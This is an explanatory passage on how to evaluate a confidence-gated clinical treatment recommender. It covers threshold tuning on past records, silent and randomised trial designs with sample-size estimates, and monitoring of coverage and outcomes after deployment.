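Past records show how deferred patients did under usual care, but not how they would have done under the withheld recommendations. Researchers can estimate the effect of using those recommendations by evaluating the combined policy again at a lower τ. If the estimated value rises from 0.62 to 0.63 when τ falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the recommendations with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 seem worth using. But the second estimate is less certain because the policy accepts recommendations at more steps, and researchers still need separate data to test the final choice of τ.

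### Silent trials and randomised trials

In a *silent trial*, the program runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. The clinic can find out whether data arrive in time, how often the gate accepts, and whether its staff could handle the deferrals. Because the program doesn't influence doctors' choices, the clinic can also check whether those choices still match the behaviour policy estimated from old records. A silent trial can't show how doctors respond to recommendations or whether patients benefit.

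A randomised trial can evaluate a gated recommender. The simplest design assigns patients to usual care or to the gated program and compares everyone's outcomes, including those of deferred patients. But this design is very inefficient when the gate changes few decisions. If the diuretic policy really reduced mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, a trial would need about 32,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 6,805 stays a year, the Michigan hospital would need nearly ten years to enrol both groups.

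Researchers could instead randomise only patients who reach a disputed state and either show or hide the recommendation. Detecting a fall from 3.8% to 2.2% would require about 1,800 patients per group, or less than two years of admissions. If doctors' responses halved the effect, the trial would need about 8,000 per group. This design also wouldn't measure harm to deferred patients, such as longer waits. Researchers would have to randomise whole wards or clinics to measure that.

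Zhao also recommends *micro-randomised* trials, which randomise the same person at each decision, for frequent, low-risk decisions such as phone reminders. This design suits a reminder about a blood test better than a drug whose effects last for weeks.

Even a randomised trial measures only average effects, because no one observes how a patient would have done on the other treatment. It can show that patients like the woman with diabetes do better when the gate accepts, but not whether the recommendation for her was right.

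Zhao calls prospective evaluations of healthcare reinforcement learning scarce. The examples in Zhao's review include trials of activity messages on mobile phones and a study of automated anaesthesia in volunteers, but no trial of a confidence-gated treatment recommender. Such a trial may exist, because the review covers the literature only through 2025 and isn't meant to be exhaustive.

### Monitoring after launch

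Lower bounds from old records assume that patients and treatment stay the same. Deployment can change both, so Zhao's *evidence ladder* ends with monitoring after deployment, one rung above prospective study. A clinic should track the program's recommendations, its uncertainty, clinicians' overrides, data quality, and outcomes by patient group. A substantial change in any of these should trigger a review, a return to the earlier system, or a new prospective evaluation.

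Coverage is a useful early warning because the clinic can measure it immediately, while outcomes may take months. If the gate normally accepts 400 of 1,000 visits a month, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 30, so a drop to 330 would be worth investigating. Stable coverage doesn't rule out a problem, since a change like the new laboratory in the earlier example wouldn't lower confidence.

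Successful deployment also removes the data needed for later checks. If doctors follow nearly every accepted recommendation, the new records contain almost no similar patients who got a different treatment. Where it is still unclear which treatment is better, the clinic could hide a random 10% of accepted recommendations from doctors. With 400 accepted a month, that would provide about 480 comparison cases a year.
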